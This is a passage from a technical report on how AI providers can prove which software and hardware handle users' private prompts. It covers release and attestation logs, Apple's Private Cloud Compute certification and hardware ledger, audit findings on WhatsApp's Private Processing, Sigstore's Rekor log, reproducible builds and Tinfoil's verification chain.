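A client would hardly notice the difference, since its proof would grow by less than half a kilobyte. Monitors would have to download far more, but they wouldn't have more software to read, because a short program could group the million attestations by measurement into the same 52 releases.

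The operator's workload is a more serious problem. Registering an AMD node took the prototype 218 milliseconds, so 20,000 registrations in a row would take about 73 minutes. The prototype also re-signs all its records whenever one changes. That took 180 milliseconds for 454 records, but each registration can add up to 450, so this fleet could have about nine million. At the same rate, re-signing them after a single change would take about an hour. A large fleet would need a better signing method or many separate name servers, and the design does allow a server to delegate parts of its namespace to others.

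Neither kind of log has to contain prompts, but a log of attestations can still reveal sensitive information. In aDNS, an attestation includes the node's hardware identity, firmware patch level and network address. Competitors could use the log to estimate the fleet's capacity, and an attacker could identify machines that were behind on updates. If every connection produced its own attestation in answer to the client's nonce, the log would also reveal when people used the service. aDNS avoids this by having each node attest its keys when it registers, with a timestamp instead of a nonce.

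In return, investigators get much better evidence. Suppose someone discovers that release 42 leaked prompts. The release log shows only that clients would have accepted release 42 from the day its entry appeared. The attestation log also shows which nodes registered with it and when each one registered with a newer release. The attestation log could also help after a hardware failure. Someone with a stolen chip key would have to log a forged attestation before any client that required logging would accept it, and investigators might then find one chip apparently running in two places.

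The number of registrations doesn't measure the size of the fleet, because a registered node may never receive a request and a machine that never registers leaves no entry.

Clients could also keep the evidence themselves. If a phone saved the attestations it accepted, its owner could later check whether any request had gone to a node running release 42, without needing a public list of the provider's machines. Apple's guide describes its Apple Intelligence Report as the transparency data available on client devices. But an investigator would have to collect such records from many users to reconstruct what the fleet had run.

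### A malicious release that the provider logs openly

Suppose the provider logs a backdoored release 44 and installs it on 500 nodes. Every check passes, the nodes receive data, and the claim about the fleet remains true, because release 44 is publicly listed.

Target diffusion makes the attack less selective. Without it, the provider could put release 44 on one node and route one victim there. To have a good chance of reaching a particular user under target diffusion, the provider has to install the release widely, which exposes a large share of its other users too. If 500 of the 20,000 nodes run the release and each request goes to a set of 40, the chance that a set includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%. The provider could instead write code that acts only when the victim's name appears in a prompt. Routing can't prevent that, but the code would be part of the release,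 where an inspector might find it.

Apple commits to publishing the software within 90 days of its log entry, or once relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. Until then, outsiders can see that a release exists and what its measurements are, but they may not be able to read the code. A provider that released weekly under the same limit could issue twelve newer releases before it had to publish the binary for release 44. Users may therefore rely for up to three months on software that is publicly listed but not open to inspection.

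Mortensen sketches a stricter client that accepts a measurement only if it is both in the log and on a list of reviewed releases. This would stop release 44 instead of just recording it, provided the reviewers caught the backdoor. It would also delay every urgent patch until the review was finished, and the list itself could differ between users.

### Nodes that clients never meet

A release log has no entries for nodes, so nobody can count them from it. If the provider owned another 300 servers and never offered them to clients, those servers could run anything without making the claim false. The same is true of a second service that the provider ran for customers whose software doesn't check attestation. A regulator who wanted to know what all of a company's AI servers were doing would learn nothing about these machines from the log. Once the provider offers an idle node to conforming clients,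 the node has to pass the usual check.

Some nodes receive user data even though no client checks them directly. A request may need several machines, one to plan the work and others to run a model or decode a video. In Apple's system, nodes validate other nodes' attestations on behalf of the user's device, according to the contents list that ConductAtlas captured. Apple calls this transitive trust. Google uses the same arrangement in Private AI Compute, its service for private requests, where an attested front end passes data to other attested servers. For the initial release, Google relied on an external auditor to validate the design and planned to add more ways for outsiders to check it.

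The client can extend the claim about the fleet to these nodes one step at a time. It has established that the first node runs listed software. If that software forwards data only to nodes whose measurements are also in the log, the second node runs listed software as well, and the same reasoning covers the third. But each step now relies on what the software does, so somebody has to read the forwarding code and confirm that it makes the check, which wasn't necessary for the claim about the first node. Each forwarding node must also check measurements against the same log that the public sees, since a node that accepted a false log would pass the user's data to unlisted software.

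### Browsers that cannot check attestation

An ordinary browser checks a website's certificate but has no built-in way to check what software holds the matching private key. People who use an AI service through a web page are therefore not conforming clients unless something else does that second check for them.

Tinfoil (2025) explains that its chat site runs the whole verification in the user's browser. But the provider also supplies the page, so it could send one visitor a script that displays a green tick without verifying anything. Cloudflare's *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web* proposes putting the code of web applications in a public append-only log too. A manifest would list the digests of a site's scripts, so the manifest's digest alone would determine the entire site. The browser could then check the page against the log, much as a phone checks a server release,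 but browsers would first have to support the scheme.

Other designs work with existing browsers. Beekman, Manferdelli and Wagner proposed one such design, Attestation Transparency, in 2016. Beekman's dissertation, *Improving Cloud Security using Secure Enclaves*, describes it as an extension of Certificate Transparency that also lets people see which services exist and what they do. Each service runs in a TEE and attests to its software.

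This helps browser users indirectly. To divert a visitor to an ordinary server, the provider needs a logged certificate for that server under the same domain, at least if the visitor's browser enforces Certificate Transparency. Anyone watching the logs can then find a certificate with no suitable attestation behind it. A few well-equipped observers can do this checking for everyone, with no change to the visitor's software, but they may find the certificate only after the visitor has sent data to the wrong machine.

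aDNS tries to prevent such certificates from being issued in the first place. It takes advantage of the fact that a certificate authority usually asks the naming system whether an applicant controls a domain. If the name server for that domain runs in a TEE and vouches only for attested nodes, the provider can't easily get a certificate for any other machine:

1. A new node generates its keys inside a TEE. It obtains an attestation that covers its code, its configuration, its public keys and the domain name it will serve.
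2. The node sends the attestation to the aDNS server. The server compares it with the domain's registration policy, which states what software and hardware the domain accepts, and publishes the node's address and key only if it complies.
3. The node asks the aDNS server to obtain a web certificate. The server has already published a record that names the one authority allowed to issue certificates for the domain and the method that the authority must use.
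4. The authority sets a challenge that only the domain's name server can answer. The aDNS server answers it for the node's attested key, and the authority issues an ordinary certificate.

A browser that connects later accepts the certificate as usual, and only a node that met the policy should hold the matching key. The policy can be loose, since aDNS enforces whatever rules the service's owner writes and doesn't check whether they protect anyone's privacy. But the rules are public, and each change to them goes into the log.

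The browser has to trust more parties than a phone that checks attestations itself. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues list its DNS resolver, the certificate authorities, the service's aDNS server and the server one level above that in the naming hierarchy. A client that holds its own policy for the service can instead treat the published attestation as untrusted data and verify it directly. The researchers wrote a Firefox extension to show how a browser might do this. Verification took 13 milliseconds for an AMD attestation and 27 for an Intel one, and it ran while the browser set up its encrypted connection. The time to the first request was 41 milliseconds with or without verification.

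Without such an extension, the browser is still vulnerable to a careless certificate authority. An authority might ignore the record and confirm the request by emailing the domain's owner, who could then obtain a valid certificate for an unattested server. Certificate Transparency would reveal the certificate, but the browser would already have accepted it. The claim about the fleet therefore has an exception for browsers. A node that received their data may have run unlisted software, though it would have needed a certificate that would probably appear in the public logs.

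The deterrent works best if the provider can't tell which visitors are checking, because otherwise it could attack only those who aren't. aDNS helps somewhat, since a checking client fetches the attestation through the naming system's ordinary caches and the server it is about to contact doesn't necessarily see the query.

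## Recording which machines belong to the fleet

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip measured the software, but it doesn't show where the chip is or who can open the server it's in. AMD and Intel sell their server processors to anyone, and when a provider publishes its node software for inspection, outsiders can run it too. Someone who boots the same image in the same configuration on the right kind of processor gets a report with the same measurement as a node in the provider's data centre, and a client will find that measurement in the log. The claim about the fleet therefore needs its sixth premise, that the provider guards the attesting machine.

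Suppose an attacker has such a machine in a workshop and can redirect a user's traffic to it. The client sends a new nonce, and the machine returns a new report that covers the nonce and its own connection key. Binding the key to the report stops a relay, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the report and the connection come from the same machine. The client has reached real protected hardware running the right software, but the hardware belongs to the attacker. Research published in 2026 on attested connections calls this a diversion attack.

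The attacker still has to get the data out, which is easier with physical access to the machine. AMD's processors encrypt the memory of a protected virtual machine, but they use an ordinary table in the same memory chips to guard against tampering. The hypervisor can't alter the table, but Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that someone who built their own memory chips could. Graphics processors are more exposed. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) acknowledges that NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, and relies partly on the chip's packaging and the speed of the memory connection to make tapping impractical.

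### The gap in WhatsApp's design

Private Processing is Meta's system for running AI features, such as message summaries, on WhatsApp messages that Meta is not supposed to read. Meta hired two security firms to review it before launch, and both found that clients couldn't tell Meta's machines from anyone else's.

Bakos Lang and colleagues did their review for one of these firms, NCC Group, over 115 person-days in the first half of 2025. They observed that a WhatsApp client can verify that the expected software is running on the expected kind of hardware, but that this hardware is "not necessarily one of those maintained by Meta". There was some indirect evidence of Meta's involvement. The client encrypts its connection to the node a second time, with the public key of a gateway that Meta runs, so a successful connection must have passed through Meta's infrastructure.

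Meta considers a case in which the outside company that relays WhatsApp traffic diverts one user to a cluster of malicious TEEs that pass every client check. Meta answers that only the gateway holds the private key needed to open the requests. This helps against outsiders but may not stop malicious insiders, who come first in Meta's own list of attackers. The gateway removes this layer of encryption before it forwards the connection, so whoever controls the forwarding could send it to any AMD machine that runs the right image.

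Bakos Lang and colleagues considered physical attacks on the processor unlikely, because they take custom tools, rare skills, time and some luck. They assumed that clients would verify device identities, so that only Meta's machines could take part. Without that check, an attacker could buy a processor, practise on it for as long as necessary and then use it against users. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports that attestation "is not bound to Meta-specific machines", one of eight findings out of 28 that the firm rated high in severity.

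### When a chip's key leaks

A thief who extracts a chip's signing key can use any computer to sign a report that contains a measurement from the log and a connection key the thief chose. This violates the first premise, that the hardware reports its measurements truthfully, and the sixth.

AMD's certificates offer limited protection against stolen chip keys. An AMD service returns the certificate for a chip's key when given the chip's identifier and firmware versions. Bakos Lang and colleagues report that each certificate is valid for seven years and that AMD's revocation lists cover only the intermediate certificates above it, so AMD cannot revoke an individual chip. Clients can insist on newer firmware, which gives the chip a different key. This shuts out a thief who has only the old key, but it may not stop one who has extracted the secret from which the chip derives all its keys, as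 researchers have done with an older generation of AMD chips.

Even a check for newer firmware is easy to get wrong. A chip's firmware version appears in both the report, which the firmware writes, and the certificate, which AMD signs. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), WhatsApp's client originally relied on the version in the report, so an attacker with compromised old firmware could have entered a newer number. The client now checks the version in AMD's certificate and rejects anything below a minimum set in the client's code.

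The same review found that Meta's reports contained no nonce. An attacker who broke into one node once could have saved its report and connection keys and used them on a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Meta now includes a random value from each client's connection request as the nonce, which makes a saved report useless. The nonce does not protect against someone who holds the chip's signing key, because they can sign a new report for every client.

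A client that consults a list of the chips in the fleet will reject a genuine processor that the provider never bought, whether or not anyone has extracted its key. The provider can also remove a chip from the list if it knows the chip's key has leaked, which AMD's certificates don't allow. An attacker then has to obtain a key from a listed machine by breaking into a data centre, finding a flaw that works remotely or reaching the hardware before delivery. If nobody notices the theft, the client will accept the attacker's forged reports because they appear to come from a listed machine.

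### How Apple certifies its own servers

Apple's original Private Cloud Compute fleet implements such a list as a set of certificates, one for each node. Apple described the start of the process in 2024, and the accounting firm EY examined its later stages for an audit report dated June 25, 2026. A server goes through these steps:

1. At the factory, staff make an inventory of the server's components and photograph them at high resolution. They then seal the server and activate a switch that detects tampering.
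2. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams compare records from independent sources, and an observer from outside Apple watches the process. The aim is to confirm that the server is in the same state as when it left the factory.
3. Apple holds a signing ceremony, a scripted procedure that may cover thousands of nodes at once. Software first confirms that staff are using an approved version of the ceremony tools. The tools then ask each node for its measurements and compare them with the approved values in the transparency log.
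4. A node must pass all five of the ceremony's checks, and the controls require a quorum of several people, so one employee can't approve a machine alone.
5. An offline certificate authority signs a certificate for keys rooted in the node's Secure Enclave. Users' devices refuse to send data to any node whose certificate they can't validate.

Because of the comparison with the log in step 3, a node must be running publicly listed software before it can join the fleet. The user's device still has to do its later check, because the node will keep the same certificate through many restarts and newer releases.

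A device only has to verify a signature to make the check, so it doesn't need to download a list or know how many machines exist. An attacker's own Apple computer would fail because it has no certificate from the ceremony. But the device relies on Apple to certify only the right machines. If enough of the quorum colluded to certify a server in somebody's laboratory, the device couldn't distinguish that certificate from any other.

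EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Auditors could test the tools by making the tools print every query behind a check and then repeating the query by hand. The audit is better evidence than Apple's word, but it gives reasonable assurance about a process and isn't an inspection of every server.

The audit is weaker on physical protection, which matters most for the sixth premise. Apple keeps some nodes in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and relies on those companies for physical security there. EY did not examine their controls, so the evidence that these nodes are guarded comes from the companies' own audit reports, which Apple reviews each year but EY did not evaluate. The audit also describes only nodes built on Apple silicon, not the machines that Apple began using in Google's data centres in 2026.

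### The ledger for Google's data centres

In those data centres, Apple runs its software on hardware that another company owns, houses and repairs. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, the servers use NVIDIA Blackwell graphics processors and Titan, a security chip that Google designs and installs across its fleet. Titan helps establish that a server's hardware is intact and that it booted properly.

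Confidential computing normally leaves the host (the hypervisor and everything else outside the protected virtual machine) out of the attestation and treats it as untrusted. But a hostile host can sometimes infer secrets from side effects such as timing, so Apple requires the host's firmware and operating system to be verified too. Apple and Google developed an open-source host stack for this purpose. Apple also keeps the keys that nodes attest in a separate protected virtual machine that takes no outside input.

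To establish which physical machines are in the fleet, Apple maintains what it calls a "cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger" of all the Google Cloud hardware that Private Cloud Compute uses. Apple says the ledger is meant to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks, in which someone alters equipment before it enters service. To get a doctored server into the fleet, an attacker would have to get it listed in the ledger or substitute it for a machine already listed. If the ledger is truly append-only, any entry for the doctored server would remain after the attacker removed the machine, and investigators could trace it.

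Google has custody of the machines and Apple keeps the record of them, so a dishonest employee at either company can't both swap a server and change the record to match. Meta lacks this separation, as do Apple's own data centres, because the same company keeps the record and controls the machines.

Apple introduced the ledger in a single sentence on June 8, 2026. The announcement doesn't specify who can read the ledger, whether users' devices check it, what an entry contains or how many machines it lists. Apple's wording, "all Google Cloud hardware", could refer to whole servers or to their individual components. InfoQ (2026) interpreted the sentence to mean that Apple tracks every physical component independently. That would be a stronger protection than a list of servers, because a technician could replace a graphics card in a listed server without changing the server's identity.

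Later in June, Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, spoke about the system at the Confidential Computing Summit. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), he presented four levels of security for cloud AI, numbered 0 to 3. Level 2 includes verifiable software and protection against targeting, and only level 3 adds defences against supply-chain attacks on hardware. The article mentions "cryptographically verifiable hardware inventories" but doesn't explain how anyone outside Apple would verify one.

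Apple promised an update to its security guide later in 2026. In November, *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) still relied on the June announcement to describe the Google deployment. That announcement described protections that Apple would phase in during a summer preview, so it isn't evidence that the ledger covered every machine from the first day.

### Two roots of trust

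The ledger would be little use if an attacker could forge a listed machine's identity. Apple requires two independent roots of trust for sensitive components, which makes forgery harder and should also keep out a processor bought on the open market. If the two roots for some component were Intel's and Google's, such a processor would lack the Titan chip needed for Google's half of the evidence. Apple hasn't published which vendors vouch for which components, so this pairing is only an example.

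Husain and Nguyen make the opposite point, that the deployment also enlarges the set of vendors, firmware and supply chains that users have to trust. Both points are right, as some arithmetic shows. Assume an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any given vendor, independently of the others. If a forgery needs keys from two vendors, the chance of success falls to 0.01%. But if a hidden flaw in any one of three vendors' genuine products is enough to leak data, the chance of a leak rises to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The second root protects against false statements about what a machine is running, but not against a flaw in firmware that all parties correctly report.

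### WhatsApp's log of host certificates

In response to its reviewers, Meta now lists authorised host identities among the items it submits to an outside log run by Cloudflare, which also logs Meta's software. These entries have their own category, which Meta describes as transparency for the certificates AMD issues for individual chips. Cloudflare signs a digest of each item, and a node can present the signature as proof that the item was logged. Meta states that the log is a simple list without a Merkle tree, so clients rely on Cloudflare's signature, whereas Apple's devices could verify an inclusion proof.

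With a Merkle tree, the client's extra work would still be small. For a fleet of 20,000 machines with one certificate each, an inclusion proof needs at most 15 digests, or 480 bytes.

The October 2026 version of Meta's guide suggests, but doesn't say outright, that WhatsApp clients currently require a log signature for the chip's certificate. A node verifies the log signatures on the items it loads from outside, including platform certificates, and puts those signatures into the evidence it sends. The client must then verify every log signature that its policy for that service expects. It also traces the chip's certificate to AMD's root key, but any genuine AMD chip would pass that check. If the policy requires a log signature for the chip's certificate, the client refuses unlisted machines. Otherwise, the log only helps people investigate afterwards.

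Meta classes host identities as auditable, meaning it will release them to eligible researchers. Anyone can ask Cloudflare for the log's latest entry numbers and submission times. WhatsApp also lets users export a report of their requests that includes the certificate chain of each chip involved. A researcher with Meta's list could compare it with such a report to find out whether an unlisted machine had handled the user's messages.

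### Evidence of location for rented machines

Many AI providers rent their servers and can't inspect the hardware or photograph it at the factory. They may have only the cloud company's word that their virtual machine runs in its data centre.

Google offers a registry for looking up a host's platform identifier, which is unique to each physical machine. A client, or an auditor acting for many clients, could look up the identifier in a node's evidence to check whether the machine belongs to Google. The result is only as reliable as Google's record, but Google has little reason to vouch for a server in someone else's possession. The lookup doesn't establish which customer is using the machine. An attacker who rented a server from Google and booted the same image would pass, though they would then have to defeat the TEE without physical access to the server.

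Proof of Cloud, proposed in 2025, aims to supply evidence of data-centre location along with the attestation. The cloud company vouches for the platform, and the client checks that the company's statement and the processor's report concern the same machine. Without this check, an attacker could combine a report from a machine in its own workshop with a location statement from a rented server.

Both approaches work best when the cloud company and the AI provider are separate. A small provider that wanted to read its users' prompts would need help from the cloud company to tamper with the hardware. If a company runs the AI service in its own data centres, as Meta does, the company that vouches for the location is also the one users want protection from.

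### Comparing the records

| Record | Who can read it | Do clients check it? | Does it support a count of machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's node certificates | Apple; auditors examine the process, and each device sees the certificates of the nodes it is offered | Yes | Not for the public |
| Apple's ledger of Google hardware | Not announced | Not announced | It could, since it covers all the hardware, but Apple has published no figure |
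| WhatsApp's host-certificate log | Eligible researchers; anyone can see when Meta adds entries | Implied by Meta's guide but not stated | Of authorised chips, for researchers with the full list |
| Google's host registry | Whoever looks up an identifier | Only if the developer adds the lookup | No, a lookup concerns one machine |
| Proof of Cloud | There is no shared list; the evidence comes with the connection | Yes, in a client that adopts it | No |

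The third column matters more than the second for blocking a diversion attack. Apple's certificates protect users, even though the public can't list them, because every device requires one. A fully public ledger would not prevent the attack if no client checked it.

Public access matters for detecting dishonesty by the provider, but it is less useful for hardware than for software. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar release in the log can download the image and study it. A chip's identifier doesn't show where the chip is, so to check an entry, somebody has to visit the data centre, find the server and confirm that it is the one listed. Apple's outside observer and EY's auditors do part of this work, but neither gives the public a way to repeat it.

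### Counting machines from a ledger

A hardware ledger could show the maximum size of a fleet if clients enforced it, which a log of releases can't do. If clients refuse every unlisted machine, the provider can't serve them from hidden servers, so the number of listed machines is the most that could have received their data. The true number may be lower, because the provider could list machines it never uses. If clients don't check the ledger, the fleet could be larger or smaller than the list.

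The entries also have to correspond to machines. AMD's chip keys change with the firmware, so a provider that updates 20,000 servers once will have 40,000 certificates for them. A reader would have to group the certificates by chip identifier to count the servers. An append-only ledger also keeps its old entries, so it needs new ones to record machines leaving the fleet, or the total will only grow. A list of host processors doesn't show how many graphics processors are attached to them, which determines how much AI work the fleet can do.

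Even a well-kept ledger can undercount machines, because it records identities. If someone extracts the key of one listed chip and installs it on 50 other machines, clients will accept all 50, and the ledger will still list only one chip. If clients shared the attestation reports they received, they might notice one chip serving an implausible number of users or running two releases at once.

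## Linking a running image to its source and signer with Rekor

A client that finds a node's measurement in a log still doesn't know who built the image or which source code went into it. An inspector who has the image can measure it and confirm the match, but would then have to work out what gigabytes of machine code do. Source code is far easier to read, but reading it helps only if there is evidence that the image was built from it.

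Sigstore, an open-source project that offers free signing services, supplies part of that evidence. The non-profit Linux Foundation manages its transparency log, Rekor. Sigstore's *Rekor* describes a log in which any software maintainer or build system can record signed information about what it made, whereas Apple's log holds only Apple's own server software.

### How a build gets into the log

Suppose a provider builds release 42 of its node software on GitHub Actions, a service that runs build jobs for code stored on GitHub. The job follows a script called a workflow. Instead of keeping a long-lived signing key that somebody could steal, the job gets a new one for each release:

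1. GitHub gives the job a signed token. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* explains that the token includes information about the workflow and the source repository.
2. The job creates a key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also signs a value from the token to prove that it holds the private key.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate for the public key. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* lists what goes into it, including the workflow's identity and the name of the service that vouched for it. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for ten minutes.
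4. The job computes the digest of the finished image and signs it. It can then discard the private key.
5. The job sends the digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor. Rekor adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof, which the job saves with the other evidence in a file called a bundle.

Most clients will see release 42 long after its certificate has expired, so the bundle includes a trustworthy timestamp showing that the job signed the image during the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. The client checks that the certificate chains to Sigstore's root key and contains the expected identity, and it verifies the signature, the timestamp and the inclusion proof. It can do all of this without contacting Rekor.

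### What an entry proves

The entry proves that somebody able to act as this workflow signed this digest and that the signature is in a public log, but not that any server runs the image. Calimero Network's *Verification & Measurement* makes the same distinction for the company's protected nodes. Signatures establish where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since, but only attestation can establish what a running machine loaded, so operators have to check both.

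A Rekor entry doesn't show that an image is trustworthy. Anyone can get a Fulcio certificate, so an attacker could log a backdoored image under their own identity and receive a valid inclusion proof. A client that accepted every image logged in Rekor would gain almost nothing. The client must also check that the certificate names the provider's own repository and workflow, which is as important as checking the proof.

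That check depends on who controls the repository. A thief with a maintainer's account could change the source and let the usual workflow build and sign the result, and every client would accept it. Signing would still leave a public log entry, though, so the provider could notice a signature that doesn't match any of its releases.

### Version 2, and why version 1 is still the default

The first version of Rekor's public log dates from January 2021. Sigstore released an early version of the replacement for that version on April 17, 2025, and made it generally available on October 10, 2025.

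Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the new version stores its tree as static tiles, as the newer web certificate logs do. Sigstore plans to start a new log periodically, with the year in its address, and freeze the old one. The server collects submissions into batches, so a build job waits a few seconds for its proof. A separate service now issues timestamps, and the log has no search index. Sigstore also removed most of the entry types, keeping one for a signature on a file's digest and one for a signed statement about a file. The design also allows for witnesses, outside parties who co-sign checkpoints.

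NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* gives a practical reason to switch to version 2. The developers of AICR, an NVIDIA software project, wanted to find any signature made in their name that their releases hadn't produced. Version 1 can't be searched by the identity in a certificate, so this meant reading every entry in the log, and their scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Version 2 lets a reader download entries in blocks of 256, which makes the scan roughly 100 times faster, about twice the speed needed to keep up with the log.

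Sigstore had intended to make version 2 the default for signing, but in 2026 it announced that the public service would stay with version 1 for the foreseeable future. Version 2 requires clients to behave differently, and older clients can't verify its entries. The move to signatures that resist quantum computers will also break clients. By waiting, Sigstore may spare its users one of the two disruptions. Version 2 remains available in production for anyone who opts in.

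The quantum-resistant design may be a larger change than the move to tiles. In *Simplicity through Transparency*, Blauzvern presents a plan to rebuild Sigstore around the log, so that a client needs only a signed checkpoint as evidence.

An AI provider that writes its own client can adopt version 2 now, since it controls both the signing and the checking. The change helps outsiders more than the client, whose proof is small under either version. Outsiders have little chance of catching a false release if they can't read the log fast enough.

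Version 2 also stores less of the record. It omits the signed statements themselves, and Sigstore has since changed it so that clients need to submit only a digest of each one. A reader of the log may therefore see that a provider's workflow signed a statement but be unable to read it, so the provider has to publish the statement elsewhere and keep it available.

### The chain from source to node

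The chain of evidence for release 42 now runs from a GitHub repository to a processor in a data centre, and it can fail at any of five links.

| Link | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source to build | The certificate identifies the repository and workflow | Someone commits malicious code, or the build downloads an unreviewed dependency |
| Build to image | A signed record of the build, or an identical rebuild | A compromised build machine or compiler inserts code |
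| Image to expected measurement | A calculation that others can repeat | The calculation leaves out something the node loads later |
| Expected measurement to Rekor entry | Signature, certificate and inclusion proof | An attacker signs under the provider's identity, or Rekor's operator shows the client a different log |
| Rekor entry to node | An attestation with the same measurement | An attacker forges the report with a stolen chip key |

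The third link is needed because the processor reports a measurement of the whole launch, not a digest of the image file. A well-designed build job therefore computes the expected measurement and signs a statement containing it.

*Transparency has value* argues that when the measured software includes a cloud company's own firmware, the company must either publish the firmware's source or let customers supply a replacement. Otherwise, a client can confirm that the measurement matches exactly, but nobody outside the company can read the first code that runs.

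### Reproducible builds and signed provenance

Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was built, including the source version and the tools. A client can check the signature on every connection, but a build machine under an attacker's control could compile altered code and sign a record naming the unaltered source. Practical CoCo's *Reproducibility*, a guide to protected containers, therefore counts the build system among the things a user has to trust.

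A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Lebon (2026), in *Reproducible builds in Project Hummingbird*, explains why this matters for container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. A dishonest builder can put malware in an image and publish a list of contents that omits it. Anyone who rebuilds a reproducible image can catch this by comparing their copy with the published one bit for bit.

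Practical CoCo ranks reproducible builds above provenance on the grounds that they require no trust in any builder. This slightly overstates their advantage. If everyone uses the same backdoored compiler, they will all get the same backdoored image, and the digests will match. Someone also has to rebuild the image for users, who may not get the result until after they have sent their data.

The two methods work well together. Provenance lets a phone accept release 42 within minutes of the build. A researcher can rebuild the image a week later, and if the result differs, the signed record is evidence against the build service, as Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues point out. The developers of Dangerzone, a program for opening suspicious documents safely, similarly sign their container image and make it reproducible. Their *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026) explains that they do both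 because they don't trust the registries that distribute the image.

Outsiders can't rebuild software whose source is secret. For this case, *Attestable Audit* uses attestable builds, which Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025. The developer compiles the code inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a report that links the digest of the source to the measurement of the compiled result. The paper adds a second TEE that runs automated security tests on the same source and reports the outcome. A client can then learn that the running image came from code that passed certain tests, without seeing the code. The client still has to trust the compiler and the testing tools. The developer could also run many tests and present only the favourable results, so clients should decide in advance which tests they require.

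### Google's Confidential Federated Computations

Google collects statistics and improvements to machine-learning models from people's phones. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which phones encrypt this data and only programs in TEEs can decrypt it. Knowing which programs run isn't enough to ensure privacy, because the same program could compute a total over a million people or over one. The results also need enough random noise to hide any individual's contribution, and repeated runs on the same data could let somebody average the noise away.

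Each upload therefore carries an access policy that specifies which programs may process the data, in what order, how many times and with how much noise. One example policy allows only one step that selects data and one noisy sum. A program called the ledger, which also runs in a TEE, holds the decryption keys and releases them only for uses that the policy permits.

In the simpler version of the system, the phone compares the ledger's software and the policy with a list of approved digests, then keeps a record of what it accepted. Someone can inspect that record on their own phone, but they might have to inspect every participating phone to find every program and policy in use.

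A March 2025 revision uses Rekor to remove this limitation. Google signs each access policy and the digests of the ledger's firmware, kernel and application. It publishes these signatures, called endorsements, in Rekor, and a phone can reject any endorsement that lacks an inclusion proof. If all phones do this, anyone who monitors the log for Google's signing key can list every ledger program and policy that a phone might accept. From the policies, they can find the programs that process the data and check their source and build instructions.

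Logging policies matters as much as logging programs, because a release log that covered only code would not record a change from a noisy sum to an exact one if that change were made in a setting.

Eichner and colleagues treat Rekor's operator as a separate potential adversary, because an independent organisation runs the log. Google couldn't hide an endorsement from the public without that organisation's help or signing key. Phones could also require endorsements from several parties, such as an outside auditor, but the production system didn't do this at the time of the revision.

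The design also allows some secret code. A proprietary function may process one person's data at a time, but only if it keeps no data from one person to the next and passes its output to open-source code that limits each person's contribution and adds the noise. The noise protects people whatever the secret function does, so outsiders don't need to read that function's code. This works for statistics but wouldn't suit a chatbot, whose user wants an exact answer to their own prompt.

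### Tinfoil's AI service

Tinfoil applies the whole chain to AI models that answer such prompts. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes how a release gets from a file on GitHub to a user's client:

1. Tinfoil writes a configuration file with the digests of the components it will use and commits it to a public repository.
2. When Tinfoil tags a release, a GitHub Actions job calculates the measurements that the hardware should report. It signs them with a certificate for that workflow and records the signature in Sigstore's log.
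3. The node boots with the configuration file's digest on its kernel command line, which the processor measures. Startup code then checks the file on disk against that digest.
4. The client verifies the signed measurements and the node's attestation, and connects only if they match.

The node loads the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, only after boot. Tinfoil (2026) explains that its Modelwrap tool computes a Merkle root over the weights. That root goes into the configuration file, so the kernel can check each block when reading it. A one-time signature check would be weaker because a hostile hypervisor could alter the disk afterwards.

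Packaging the 554-gigabyte model Kimi K2 this way took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. The checks make loading a model from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but they don't slow the model once its weights are in the graphics processor's memory. Anyone can download the same version of a public model, repeat the calculation and compare the roots, but users of a private model can confirm only that the weights haven't changed.

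Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) listed GitHub, Sigstore and the compiler as things users had to trust, and described reproducible builds as a future aim. Tinfoil now builds its virtual machine image reproducibly because, as its current documentation acknowledges, the log shows which binary the job built but doesn't by itself show that the binary matches the published source. An auditor has to rebuild the image to establish that.

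By default, Tinfoil's client can accept more than one release from the expected repository, so an attacker who published a release there could get past the client. A beta feature lets users specify the exact release they trust, by its tag or digest. This would stop the attacker but delay security fixes.

Tinfoil also keeps a record of what ran, which Rekor can't provide. Each node requests a new web certificate at boot that includes a digest of its attestation report. The certificate goes into the public Certificate Transparency logs, which leaves a trace of every boot. Tinfoil doesn't yet offer a supported tool for reconstructing the history from these traces. To see the current state of the fleet, users can ask Tinfoil's router for a list of the model nodes it has accepted, with the release and expected measurement of each. They should verify the router first, since a compromised router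 could return a false list.

### Microsoft's Code Transparency Service

Readers of Rekor's log must decide for themselves whether an entry is acceptable. The Code Transparency Service, a prototype built by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft, can apply rules before it adds an entry. A provider, a build service or an independent reviewer signs a statement called a claim. If the claim satisfies the rules, the service records it and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof and a signed root.

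For a source release, the rules might require an authorised manager's signature, an increasing version number and a repository that enforces two-factor login. For a build, they might require that the job ran in a specified container inside a TEE and supplied an attestation. They can also require the provider to store source code and binaries in a reputable place that auditors can access, so that the software matching a logged digest stays available.

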